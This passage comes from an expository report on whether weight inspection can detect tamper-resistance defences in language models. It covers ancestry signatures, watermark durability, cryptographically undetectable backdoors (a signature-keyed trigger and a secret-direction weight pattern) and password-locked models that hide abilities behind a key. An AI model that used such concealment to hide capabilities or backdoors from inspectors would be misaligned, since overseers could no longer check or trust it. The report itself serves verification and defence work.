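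*Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that singular values help separate model families and sizes, while the directions in which matrices stretch their inputs help distinguish close relatives. The directions therefore seem to carry finer detail. Simple summaries of the weights often fail to tell models apart. These results fit the earlier finding that defended models have ordinary singular values, and they are a reason to look for any surviving trace in the directions.

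However, a mark of ancestry comes from a network's starting weights and from training on an enormous amount of text, whereas a defence such as TAR is a brief adjustment at the end. If the ancestry pattern is still recognisable after half a trillion tokens of further training, a few hundred steps of tamper-resistance training probably change it very little too, so a defence could easily be hard to see in the same statistics.

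Even a real pattern can mislead without controls. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a weight signature in six families of language model, but independently trained models share it. The signature could be used to test ancestry only after the shared part was separated from the part specific to each model. The paper also cites a 2022 survey of *watermarks*, marks that a developer adds to a model to prove ownership. No method in the survey reliably survived both fine-tuning and pruning. So some deliberate changes wear off, and the durability of ancestral patterns is weak evidence that a defence's side effects will last.

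Ancestry tests could still help an inspector when the owner withholds the parent model. If the inspector finds that the submitted weights descend from a public model, they can download that model and compare the two. The tests would be less useful if the owner supplied a false parent that was itself defended, since the two models really would be related.

### Could cryptography make a defence undetectable?

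*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In the paper's setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier that behaves normally. The trainer keeps a secret key for altering any input slightly so that the classifier changes its answer.

One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses a *digital signature*, which lets a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered classifier changes its answer if its input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs has no realistic chance of finding one that triggers the change, but someone with the weights might notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures.

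Their other construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a regular pattern along one secret direction. The weights look like ordinary noise to anyone who doesn't know that direction, but moving an input along it flips the classifier's answer.

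The guarantee assumes that telling this pattern from noise is computationally infeasible. Cryptographers have not proved this, but they have good reasons to believe it, because an efficient method would also solve certain lattice problems that modern encryption relies on. The guarantee also holds only against inspectors with realistic computing power, and only for comparisons between the tampered network and an honest one trained by the same procedure.

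This doesn't transfer directly to tamper-resistance training. Extensive training shapes the weights in a language model's early layers, so an owner can't simply replace them with disguised noise. More fundamentally, a backdoor can stay hidden because it affects only inputs made with the key, while resistance has to affect anyone who fine-tunes the model. If an honest model learns biology in 100 steps and the defended one takes 10,000, fine-tuning both is a practical way to tell them apart. A defence therefore can't be undetectable in this sense compared with an honest model that learns normally.

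Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild a network so that the gradient of every loss is zero, which means plain gradient descent can't train it. But an inspector who measured the gradient would immediately notice that it was exactly zero on every text.

A harder case would be a capable model that no practical test could distinguish from one honestly trained on filtered data. Both would learn slowly, so fine-tuning wouldn't tell them apart, and the owner could keep a key that restored the capability. The backdoor theorems don't settle whether anyone can build such a language model, and the attempts so far have been crude by comparison. The password-locked models of Taylor and colleagues hid their abilities behind a key in much this way, but training on a single correct answer was enough to unlock them.
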